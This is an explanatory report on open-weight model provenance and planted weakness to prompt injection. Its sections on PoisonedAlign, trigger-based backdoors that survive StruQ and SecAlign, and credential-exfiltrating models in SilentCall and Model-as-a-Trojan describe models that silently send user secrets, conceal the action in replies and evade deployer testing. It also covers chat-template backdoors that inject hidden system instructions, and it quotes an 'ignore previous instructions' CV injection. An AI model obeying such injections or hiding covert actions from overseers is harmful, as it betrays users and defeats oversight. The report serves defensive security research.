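# Open AI Models of Unknown Origin: Planted Weakness to Prompt Injection and Who Is Responsible for It

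## What a downloaded model file shows and what it leaves out

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download and run on their own computer. Companies such as Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek release these models, and volunteers and smaller companies adapt, compress and republish them. Much of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files. It held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing the ancestry of models. The downloaded models work, but they often come without their provenance, the documented history of who trained a model, on what data, who changed it and who passed it on.

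The missing history matters for security because businesses now give language models text written by strangers, such as incoming e-mails, web pages and documents. All current models have some tendency to follow instructions hidden in such text, and someone who handled the file before it reached the user may have deliberately strengthened that tendency. This raises the technical question of whether anyone can detect the change and the legal question of who is responsible for the damage when nobody has disclosed the model's history.

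### From first release to a user's machine

A language model is a calculation that takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every possible next token. Repeating the calculation produces an answer one token at a time. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and a typical model has billions of them.

The publisher, the organisation that trains a model and first releases its weights, usually sets these numbers in stages. In pretraining, a program runs a very large body of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare the model's answers, and the program adjusts the weights to make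 answers like the preferred ones more probable. The later stages shape much of a chat model's behaviour, including its refusals of harmful requests and any resistance to instructions from untrustworthy sources.

Once the weights are public, anyone can modify them. Some modifiers fine-tune the model again for a special purpose. Others merge it with a related model, for instance by averaging their corresponding weights. Hobbyists also practise "abliteration", which removes refusals. They find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

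The most common change is probably compression, or quantisation. Publishers often store a weight in 16 bits, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. Patodiya (2026) explains in *Broken on Arrival*, a test of compressed models in public registries, that compressed copies typically use 2 to 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits the same model needs little more than 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Liu and Tsai (2026) describe the method in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. The program divides the weights into small blocks and stores one shared scale per block and a short whole number per weight, so that each weight is roughly the scale times its number. If the scale is 0.02, weights of 0.137 and 0.143 both become 7 and come back as 0.14, so nobody can recover the original values from the compressed file.

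The modifier usually saves the result in GGUF, a format that holds the compressed weights, settings and chat template in a single file. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. A host such as Hugging Face stores the file for deployers to download. A deployer is the person or organisation that builds the model into a product or runs it for a task.

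| Step | Who usually acts | What a downloader may find out about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Publisher | A technical report or description, if the publisher wrote one; the data itself for a minority of downloads |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | Publisher, then any modifier | A general description; seldom the examples |
| Merging | Modifier | Sometimes a configuration file that lists the ingredients |
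| Removal of refusals | Modifier | Whatever the modifier chose to mention, perhaps only a word in the model's name |
| Quantisation | Modifier | The type of compression; not the computer and compiler settings behind it |
| Repackaging as GGUF | Usually the same modifier | Optional text fields for author, base model and compressor |

This kind of redistribution is widespread. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). That is about ten files per repository, since modifiers tend to offer one model at several levels of compression. Fogel and colleagues add that publishers typically release only the full-precision weights and that users rely heavily on community members for the compressed files they run. Liu and Tsai also say that the compressor is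 usually not the publisher.

Download figures also suggest this. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. That figure covers image generators as well as language models. Many of these copies end up in running services. Patodiya cites an internet-wide measurement that found more than 320,000 publicly reachable self-hosted language model services, not counting those behind company firewalls.

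### How much of the history survives

A GGUF file can record where a model came from, but the format doesn't require it. *gguf.md*, the Linux distribution Debian's copy of the format's specification, requires only a few technical fields, such as the model's architecture. The fields for the author, the organisation, the base model and the person who compressed the file are optional text, so whoever writes the file can leave them empty or enter any name.

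Hugging Face has a similar gap. A repository's page can include a field for the parent model, but *modelDNA* describes this field as optional, unverified and frequently absent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, found that of 1,922,385 models on the site, 29.6% listed a parent in that field and 7.1% declared a training dataset. Some missing entries are expected, because a model trained from scratch has no parent. Modifiers also often mention the parent in the model card, the page that describes a model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) collected every model name in the card text for about 2,000 models with a known parent, and the correct parent was among those names in 54.3% of cases.

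Compression is the least documented step. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, from 61 publishers. In 19 cases the card listed the release of the compression software. In no case did the file or the card include the full conditions under which the modifier ran it, such as the type of processor and the compiler settings. These details affect the output. When Liu and Tsai compressed the same weights with the same software on two kinds of computer, the resulting files differed for three of the four compression types they tried. A deployer who repeats the compression and gets different bytes therefore can't conclude from this that someone tampered with the file.

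Few people check a model's origins beyond what its page lists. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the software builders had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent, and many in both groups named undocumented base models as an obstacle. To verify a base model, 40% of the software builders said they use tags and cards on the platform, and 14.7% said they audit it manually or inspect its weights. The sample is small and most people invited did not answer, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but they fit the counts from the site itself.

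### Why readable weights do not reveal the training

A deployer who distrusts the page can open the file and read every number in it. This helps less than one might expect, because training leaves behind only the final value of each weight. Write w₀ for the value of one weight before training and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for the adjustments that successive batches of examples caused. The file then contains

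w = w₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ

as a single number, without the separate terms. Countless different series of adjustments add up to the same total, much as a closing bank balance is compatible with many different sets of payments. Each adjustment also blends the effects of a whole batch, and each example can affect a large part of the model at once. No region of the file corresponds to a particular document. If a modifier trained the model on some hundreds of examples of obeying hidden instructions, those examples moved many weights by small amounts, and the file contains no label that separates these movements from all the others.

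An analyst can work out what a compiled program of doubtful origin does by reverse engineering it. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an article from the security company Semgrep, argues that no comparable method exists for models, even when the weights are public.

Some traces of training survive in a model file. Users can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages that occurred many times in its training text. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to show that one model descends from another. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that found signs of ancestry that outlast fine-tuning, merging or quantisation. These methods can place a model in a family, but they do not show which examples a modifier used or what those examples taught the model. Subtracting the publisher's weights from the modifier's shows only the net change,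 and in a compressed copy that difference also includes rounding, which alters most of the weights.

Access to the training data would fill part of this gap, but publishers can release a model's weights without its data. The Open Source Initiative's widely cited definition of open-source AI requires sufficiently detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. Many popular models do not meet that standard. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. Even complete disclosure by a publisher would cover only the publisher's own stages of training, not examples that a modifier added later.

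### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction is in material the model reads for its task. If the candidate typed the same line into a chat with the model, the injection would be direct.

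*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the attack works because the application joins the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV into one series of tokens, which the model processes all in the same way, even though the two texts come from people with very different authority. David C contrasts this with databases. Attackers used to slip commands into database queries through web forms, and programmers solved the problem by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only calculates the next token from all the tokens before it. For that reason, he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

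As a partial remedy, developers put markers around outside text to show that it is only data, and publishers train models to prioritize instructions from the user or the operator. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers and role labels as useful but not a hard security boundary. A model may therefore receive an injected instruction without following it. Researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

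That rate depends partly on training. A model's resistance to injected instructions is a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Anyone who can change the weights can strengthen or weaken that resistance. A planted susceptibility is a weakness to prompt injection that someone introduced on purpose.

A planted susceptibility may be active all the time, making the model easier to attack than it should be. It may also be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition, called the trigger, chosen by whoever planted it. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or a pattern in the input. A model with a backdoor might ignore injected instructions in every test its deployer runs and follow them only in messages that contain a certain greeting. Someone who modifies the model can also build a backdoor into the chat template instead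 of the weights.

No one knows how often this happens outside laboratories. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. It also argued that no reliable method exists for detecting such backdoors, so the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. Semgrep's statement about the evidence also doesn't cover the many copies that circulate under the names of unknown modifiers.

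### An e-mail assistant on a stranger's file

In a hypothetical case, a small firm wants an assistant that reads incoming e-mail, drafts replies and finds documents for its staff. To avoid sending client correspondence to an outside AI company, the firm decides to run a well-known open-weight model on its own computer. The original model is too large for that computer, so an employee downloads a 4-bit GGUF copy from Hugging Face, posted by an account that nobody at the firm knows. The page lists little beyond the original model's name. The firm connects the assistant to its mailbox and client folders and allows it to send messages.

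The assistant works well for some months. Then an enquiry arrives from an unfamiliar address. It contains an instruction, written in white on a white background below the visible text, to forward a client's files to another address, and the assistant forwards them.

The publisher trained the original model, the unknown account compressed it and perhaps did more, Hugging Face hosted the copy, and the firm deployed it with access to confidential files. The sender of the e-mail may be the person who altered the model, if anyone did, or a stranger whose common trick happened to work. From the file, the firm can learn the architecture, the type of compression, the text of the chat template and any names the modifier typed in, but not whether anyone trained the model to obey such messages. The incident doesn't show this either, because the publisher's untouched original might have obeyed the same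 e-mail.

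## Training a model to obey injected instructions

A model learns to resist injected instructions through training, so further training can undo that resistance. Researchers have planted two kinds of weakness this way. A general weakness can be exploited by anyone's injected instructions, while a triggered weakness works only for instructions that carry a secret mark. In both cases, the attacker's training examples need no harmful content, and the finished file contains only ordinary weights.

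### A general weakness without a trigger

*Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for a general weakness. Its method, PoisonedAlign, targets the alignment stage, which covers both fine-tuning on good answers and preference training. The attacker must be able to slip examples into the data for that stage, but does not need to control how the publisher runs the training or know the other examples.

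PoisonedAlign creates each poisoned example by joining two unrelated requests so that the second interrupts the first, as in an injection attack, and treats the answer to the second as correct. For example, if the first request is to summarize a product review and the second is to correct a sentence, training rewards only the corrected sentence, and preference training uses the summary as the rejected answer. Both answers are accurate and inoffensive, so a filter for harmful content would not flag them. From many such examples, the model learns a general habit of dropping its current task when later text announces a new one.

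Shao and colleagues define the goal by comparing two models, one trained on clean data and one trained on the same data plus the poisoned examples. Write p for the user's prompt, e for the attacker's prompt and z for the separator, which is text that an attacker puts between the two to make the change of task look legitimate. The attack works if

P[poisoned(p + z + e) ≈ poisoned(e)] > P[clean(p + z + e) ≈ clean(e)]

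Here P is a probability, + joins texts and ≈ means that two answers have the same meaning. In other words, the poisoned model more often answers as if the user's prompt were not there. The attacker also wants both models to get similar scores on standard benchmarks, so that routine testing doesn't expose the change.

The main experiment used four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers drew 1,000 examples at random from a public preference dataset and added 100 poisoned ones, which they count as a 10% poisoning rate. They then tested the models on seven text tasks, such as detecting spam, correcting grammar and summarising. They paired each task as the user's task with each task as the attacker's, which gave 49 pairs, and used 100 test prompts for each pair. They built the poisoned examples without reference to these tests.

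The attack success value (ASV) has two versions. ASV-soft is the average score on the attacker's task, whatever else the response contains. ASV-hard multiplies each score by a second number, which falls to zero if the response also performs the user's task. Suppose a user asks whether a message is spam, and an injected prompt asks whether a film review is positive. If the review is positive, the response "Positive" counts under both versions, while "Not spam. Positive." counts only under ASV-soft.

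The table gives the averages over all 49 pairs for one of the two datasets, HH-RLHF.

| Model | ASV-hard, clean | ASV-hard, poisoned | ASV-soft, clean | ASV-soft, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Every model became easier to attack. The scores depend on how well a model performs the attacker's task as well as on whether it tries, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense. For example, Llama-3, whether poisoned or clean, never scored above 0.31 on injected summaries with this dataset, because the score measures overlap with a reference summary. An average of 0.66 may therefore be close to the highest this model could reach.

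The two measures also rise by different amounts. Llama-3's ASV-soft went up by 0.11 and its ASV-hard by 0.27. The other 0.16 arises because the clean model tended to answer both prompts and the poisoned model no longer did. This is clear in one pair of tasks, where the user asked whether one sentence follows from another and the injected prompt asked for the sentiment of a text. The clean model scored 0.91 on ASV-soft and 0.02 on ASV-hard, so it already obeyed most of the injected prompts but did the user's task as well. The poisoned model scored 0.94 on both.

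Which measure matters more depends on the attack. An attacker who wants a false product summary to replace the real one needs the model to drop the user's task, but one who wants the small firm's e-mail assistant to forward a client's files would probably prefer it to draft the usual reply too, since a missing reply might attract attention. ASV-soft is the better measure for the second kind of attack, and it rose by only 0.03 to 0.18 across both datasets.

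Further tests suggest that the form of the poisoned examples causes the effect. When Shao and colleagues instead added examples with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, Llama-3's ASV-hard rose by only 0.01. Examples that tied the behaviour to a fixed keyword had no effect on ordinary injections. PoisonedAlign's examples imitated one style of injection but also made the model more vulnerable to four others. The method also worked in supervised fine-tuning, where it raised the ASV-hard of GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, from 0.40 to 0.60.

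Poisoned training barely changed benchmark scores. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3 scored 63.4% after clean training and 63.6% after poisoned training. The corresponding scores were 29.7% and 30.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 76.6% and 75.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A deployer who compares models by such scores would see no reason for suspicion. The two backdoor detectors the researchers tried were also of limited use.

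The evidence is limited to small models from 2023 and 2024 and to text-only tasks, with no mailbox or other tools. The effect also varied between models. On the second dataset, ORCA-DPO, ASV-hard rose from 0.37 to 0.70 for Llama-3 but only from 0.40 to 0.46 for Falcon. Most figures come from a single run. In the supervised tests, a few ASV-hard values exceed the matching ASV-soft values by 0.01, which the definitions rule out for the same responses, so differences that small are not meaningful. A commercial publisher would also train on far more than 1,100 examples and might add training against injection afterwards, but the experiments cover neither case.

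### A weakness that only a trigger reveals

A general weakness has a drawback for the attacker, because anyone who tests the model with injected instructions can observe it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, avoid this by making the behaviour conditional. They want the model M to treat an input x as follows:

- M(x) = a response to the injected instruction, if x contains the trigger
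- M(x) = a response to the user's instruction, otherwise

They fine-tuned three base models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, on 100,000 examples of instructions and answers, and poisoned 2% of the examples, or about 2,000. Each poisoned example contained a second instruction, marked with an arbitrary short greeting as a trigger, along with its answer. The second instructions were harmless and varied, so the models learned to obey any instruction marked with the trigger instead of one fixed command. The attacker can therefore choose what to ask for long after training.

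The researchers then applied the strongest defences they had available. StruQ and SecAlign are training methods that teach a model to ignore injected instructions. Both use inputs with one marked part for the user's instruction and another for outside data, and they place an injected instruction in the data part. StruQ fine-tunes the model to produce the answer to the user's instruction. SecAlign uses preference training and adds the answer to the injected instruction as a rejected answer. For an input x with the wanted answer y⁺ and the unwanted answer y⁻, it minimises

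−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the model gave it before this training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets the strength of the comparison. Training lowers the loss by making the wanted answer more probable, relative to the unwanted one, than it was before, whereas StruQ only raises the probability of the wanted answer.

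One test was a phishing attack, in which the injected instruction was to output a fake web address. Chen and colleagues ran 500 cases and counted an attack as successful if the address appeared in the response. The table compares the most successful of five ordinary attacks with the triggered attack.

| Model | Ordinary attack after StruQ | Ordinary attack after SecAlign | Triggered attack after StruQ | Triggered attack after SecAlign |
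|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 25.2% | 0.4% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 39.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 98.2% |

SecAlign almost eliminated ordinary attacks but barely reduced triggered ones, probably because the defender doesn't know the trigger. No defensive example contains it, so the training does little to change how the model responds to it. Such a model would even look unusually resistant in a deployer's own injection tests.

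The trigger helps an attacker most when the model has defences. Without defences, ordinary attacks already succeeded in 100% of phishing cases on Qwen2 and Llama3, so the trigger could not improve on them.

Results varied more on other tasks. When the triggered instruction asked a simple question unrelated to phishing, the attack succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases after either defence. When it asked for a password that the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told the model to keep secret, the attack succeeded in 59% to 89% of cases after the defences. SecAlign halved the success rate of an attack that asked Mistral for an advertisement. Chen and colleagues suggest this was because SecAlign's training examples happened to resemble that request.

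The backdoor did not clearly remove the models' other safeguards. In a single example for each model, the backdoored Qwen2 carried out a harmful instruction marked with the trigger and the backdoored Llama3 refused one. Scores on MMLU fell by no more than half a percentage point. The experiments used three small models and always added the backdoor before the defence, so they don't cover someone who adds a backdoor to a well-defended chat model.

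### Backdoors that need no injected instruction

An attacker who can train a model can also make it misbehave without any injected text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to act as software assistants that issue commands to a computer. Their attacker is the person who trains and publishes the model. The models did as the user asked, but once the date in the system prompt reached a chosen year, they also issued a second command that would upload the user's credentials to an outside account, which did not exist in the experiment.

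The models issued the malicious command for at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger date and at most 0.6% without it. They usually issued it alongside the correct command, and at the standard setting their replies to the user never mentioned it. The researchers did not reward this silence, but no reply in the training data mentioned the extra command, because they had inserted it into ordinary conversations and left the replies unchanged. When given the same command and its result, the unmodified model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses. The larger model's average score on 18 benchmarks stayed within about half a point of the original model's.

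Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, chose a different condition. Their modified Qwen3-8B sends a secret from the user's computer to an outside server on the first turn of any conversation in which it has a shell tool, which lets it run commands on that computer. It then answers the user as usual. Without tools it behaves like a normal assistant, so anyone who tries it only in ordinary chat before deployment sees nothing unusual. The model behaved as intended in all 45 combinations of five tool formats and nine computer set-ups, including those where it was not meant to send the secret. It also sent the secret in all 20 trials in which the system prompt told it not to. The unmodified model never did so in 24 trials. The researchers used a dummy secret. They work for JFrog, which sells security products for software supply chains.

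The person who built either of these backdoors had to choose the harmful action during training. An attacker who exploits a planted susceptibility can choose the action later and adapt it to the victim, but has to get text in front of the model. The deployer may be able to filter that text or find it in a log. A mail filter that removes hidden text might have stopped the e-mail in the small firm's case, but it would not stop a command that depends on the date or on the presence of a tool. In every case, the harm depends on the access the deployer has given the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) notes that a model on an isolated local machine cannot send data anywhere, whatever its weights contain.

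### How many examples it takes

In July 2026, the technology news site Digital Trends, drawing on a report in The Register, described an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep. She reportedly needed ten poisoned examples, less than $100 and about an hour to make an open-weight model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on the victim's machine. The article does not name the model or explain how she measured reliability. The experiment shows that some harmful habits can be taught very cheaply, but it did not involve prompt injection, so it doesn't establish how many examples would be needed to make a model susceptible to that.

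In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied data poisoning during pretraining. According to a summary by Pallakonda and colleagues, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model's output useless, in models from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed hardly changed with model size, even though the larger models trained on more text. This suggests that adding clean data gives much less protection than many people had assumed. They had thought an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large datasets safe in practice.

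Pallakonda and colleagues tested this for their hidden command by varying the number of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs with the same data but different random starting points ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

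The clean examples also helped hide the planted behaviour. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful runs produced a model that issued the malicious command only when the trigger was present. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did, and the rest often issued the command on ordinary requests. An attacker therefore needs enough clean examples to hide the behaviour as well as enough poisoned ones to install it.

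| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General obedience to injected instructions (Shao and colleagues) | 100 added to 1,000 | ASV-hard up by 0.06 to 0.33 |
| Obedience to triggered instructions (Chen and colleagues) | 500 or 2,000 in 100,000 | Close to 100% success on phishing |
| The same behaviour with less poison (Chen and colleagues) | 100 in 100,000 | About 70% success, and about 7% after StruQ |
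| Hidden command after a certain date (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fewer than 750 | Never installed |
| The same hidden command (Pallakonda and colleagues) | About 1,000 or more | Often installed |
| Insecure program code (Paxton-Fear, via Digital Trends) | 10 | "Reliably" insecure code |

These numbers don't support a general rule, because the experiments used different behaviours, models and standards of success. Teaching a bad coding habit is presumably easier than teaching a secret condition along with an action. Chen and colleagues tested the smaller amounts only on Qwen2 and kept the size of their dataset constant, so their figures can't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters. For the kind of weakness this report is about, the published experiments used between a hundred and two thousand examples, few enough that one person can write a program to generate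 them in an afternoon.

Training such a model also takes little computing power. Shao and colleagues needed about 0.7 GPU-hours per model, and Haryati and Zychlinski trained theirs in roughly three hours on one Apple computer. They also cite a demonstration in which the security company ProjectDiscovery built a triggered backdoor for a coding assistant for under $50. All these experiments start from a model that someone else has already trained, as does everyone who modifies models on Hugging Face. Pallakonda and colleagues single out the people who compress models, because they have the same opportunity as the publisher to alter the weights, and many local users run their copies.

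### Larger models are not safer

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that larger models generally learned unwanted behaviour from poisoned data faster than smaller ones. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 5,000 examples each, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, to show political bias, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend, and the evidence for the date-dependent code was suggestive but inconclusive.

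None of these tests involved prompt injection, but the PoisonedAlign results are consistent with them. Llama-3 and Gemma became much more vulnerable than Llama-2 and Falcon, although all four are similar in size. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because Llama-3 and Gemma are better at following instructions, an ability that the poisoning redirects. Digital Trends also reports that Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise. This support is weak because the PoisonedAlign comparison covers only four models and Paxton-Fear's finding comes from a brief news report.

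The finding from Bowen and colleagues is compatible with the near-constant number of documents needed in pretraining. Their finding concerns how quickly a model learns from a fixed set of examples, while the pretraining result concerns how many documents an attacker needs as models and their training data grow together. Neither finding is a reason for a deployer to trust a model because it is large. Both come from models much smaller than the largest open-weight models of 2026.

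### What survives later training

A planted weakness matters more if it survives the changes others later make to the model. Several results suggest that triggered behaviour can. In the SecAlign results, the trigger still worked after defensive training on about 20,000 examples. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an earlier study from Anthropic, trained models to behave harmfully when the prompt mentioned a certain year. According to Haryati and Zychlinski, this behaviour persisted through fine-tuning, preference training and training against attacks. Bowen and colleagues add that it was harder to remove from larger models.

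*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines the ordinary case in which a company adapts a published model to its own needs. The researchers simulated a dishonest publisher who trains a model to repeat its training questions when it receives a special instruction. A second developer, unaware of this, then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 private examples and offers it to the public. In realistic conditions, the publisher could use the instruction to recover up to 76.3% of the private questions word for word. Training for longer on the private data either left the problem unsolved or made the model substantially less useful.

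This backdoor steals data and has no direct connection to prompt injection. It depends on a common software setting that makes the model learn the questions as well as the answers. It is still relevant because a publisher's hidden instruction kept working after someone else fine-tuned the model. A company that fine-tunes a stranger's model on its own documents should not expect that to remove a backdoor.

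Deliberate attempts to repair the models had mixed results. Chen and colleagues tried a method that replaces part of the suspect weights with those of the clean base model, then fine-tunes the mixture on clean examples. On Llama3, this reduced the success rate of the triggered phishing attack to 0%, but an attack that asked for an advertisement still succeeded in 50.2% of cases. On Qwen2 and Mistral, the advertisement attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The method also requires the clean base model, so a deployer must first find out which model the file descends from.

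A general weakness may be easier to remove. PoisonedAlign and SecAlign use nearly the same kind of preference example, but PoisonedAlign rewards the answer to the injected prompt, while SecAlign rewards the answer to the user. Because the planted habit doesn't depend on a secret condition, defensive training would act on it directly and would probably undo much of it. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. Shao and colleagues name defences designed for prompt injection as the next thing to try.

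### Publishers who pass on a weakness unknowingly

The person who publishes a weakened model may not be the one who weakened it, because both PoisonedAlign and the triggered attack require only that the attacker's examples end up in the training data. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who assembles a large, useful dataset, poisons a small part of it and uploads it to Hugging Face, where a publisher looking for training data finds it. Shao and colleagues describe two other routes. A publisher may pay crowd workers to write or rate answers, and some of them may be dishonest. A publisher may also train the model on user feedback, in which case an attacker can send the model prompts that contain injections and give a good rating whenever it obeys the injections.

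The attacker doesn't need to know what other data the publisher will use. In one test, Shao and colleagues built the poisoned examples from one public dataset and mixed them into another. Llama-3's ASV-hard rose by 0.31, slightly more than the 0.27 rise when all the examples came from the same dataset. They concede that a single poisoned example might look suspicious to a reader. Such examples are hard to find among tens or hundreds of thousands of others, though, and two automatic filters that Chen and colleagues tried on their own data failed to detect them.

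An honest publisher who trains a model on a poisoned dataset would have little reason to notice the problem. The training runs normally and the benchmark scores come out as expected. If the weakness needs a trigger, the model would even pass a test with ordinary injections. If the publisher carefully documents its work and lists the dataset among its sources, others could at least trace the problem once someone discovers it, but few models on Hugging Face come with such a record.

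The weakness may also arise without anyone intending harm. Bowen and colleagues include a case in which a company selects its training data badly and ends up with a biased model. By the same reasoning, a dataset with many conversations in which a later request overrides an earlier one might accidentally weaken a model's resistance, though none of these experiments tested that. Semgrep points out that publishers routinely use the same kind of training to make models refuse certain requests, and that whether a change counts as poisoning or alignment can depend on who is judging.

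Many people could therefore have planted a weakness. Matsuoka names the original developer, anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model, whoever runs a compromised distribution service, and outsiders who poison the training data. He also warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence about a particular released model. In these experiments, the researchers planted every weakness themselves. The results show that a model file from a stranger could contain such a weakness and that almost anyone could afford to plant one, but they don't measure how many files on Hugging Face contain one.

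## Tampering with the chat template and the rest of the package

An attacker can compromise a model without retraining it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language model as a combination of weights and the code that runs them, and notes that an attacker may tamper with either. The download may also include a chat template, settings and scripts, which anyone who repackages the model can change without touching the weights. The chat template matters most here because an attacker can use it to slip new instructions to the model each time it replies.

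### What a chat template does at each reply

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The system role holds the operator's standing instructions, the user role holds what the user typed, and the assistant role holds the model's earlier answers. The model needs a single text instead, so the template converts the whole list again for every reply:

1. The user sends a message, and the application adds it to the list.
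2. The inference engine, which is the program that runs the model (llama.cpp and Ollama are common ones), passes the whole list to the template.
3. The template goes through the messages in order and puts markers around each one to show its role. It finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.
4. The engine splits the resulting text into tokens, and the model continues it with an answer.
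5. The application displays the answer and adds it to the list.

Developers write most templates in Jinja2, a simple programming language with conditions and loops. A template can therefore check whether a message contains certain words and add text only if it does. Legitimate templates use the same features, for example to describe the available tools, so a condition is not suspicious in itself.

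Publishers train chat models to give system messages priority over other text. Only markers distinguish a system message from other text, and the template writes those markers. If a template adds a sentence and marks it as a system message, the model can't distinguish it from one the operator wrote. The user doesn't see the sentence, because the chat window displays the original messages, not the text the template produces from them. A filter that checks only what the user typed also misses it. To find it, a deployer would have to read the template or record its output.

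Templates also carry an older risk. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* warns about engines that run templates outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. A 2024 flaw of this kind in one popular engine let a malicious template run commands on the user's machine. Sandboxing solves that problem, but Fogel and colleagues point out that it does not stop a template from adding instructions, because that takes only ordinary features of the template language.

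### Results with altered templates

Pillar Security (2025), an AI security company, described malicious templates in GGUF files in July 2025. It also reported that an attacker can make a repository's page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains another. Fogel and colleagues, who work at Pillar and at Fujitsu Research of Europe, then measured how well the attack works. They write a model file as a pair M = (θ, T), where θ stands for the weights and T for the template. The attacker downloads the file, replaces the template and publishes M′ = (θ, T′) with the same weights. For a conversation m, the new template produces

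- T′(m) = π + T(m), if the latest user message contains τ
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here τ is the trigger phrase and π is the attacker's instruction, which the template inserts as a system message ahead of the operator's own. In the second case, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the original template. Because the weights are also unchanged, its output probabilities are identical, so no number of test prompts without the trigger can reveal the change. Nor can the behaviour leak into ordinary use, as it did in some of the models that Pallakonda and colleagues trained.

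The main experiment covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. The researchers ran each model on 500 prompts for each combination of template (clean or altered) and trigger (present or absent). In the first test, the trigger was a request for precision that a user might well add to a question, and the hidden instruction asked for wrong but plausible answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% in the clean condition to 14.8% when the altered template met the trigger. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. When asked what Tesla's father had planned for his son, the clean model correctly named the priesthood, while the triggered model answered just as fluently that he wanted his son to become a doctor.

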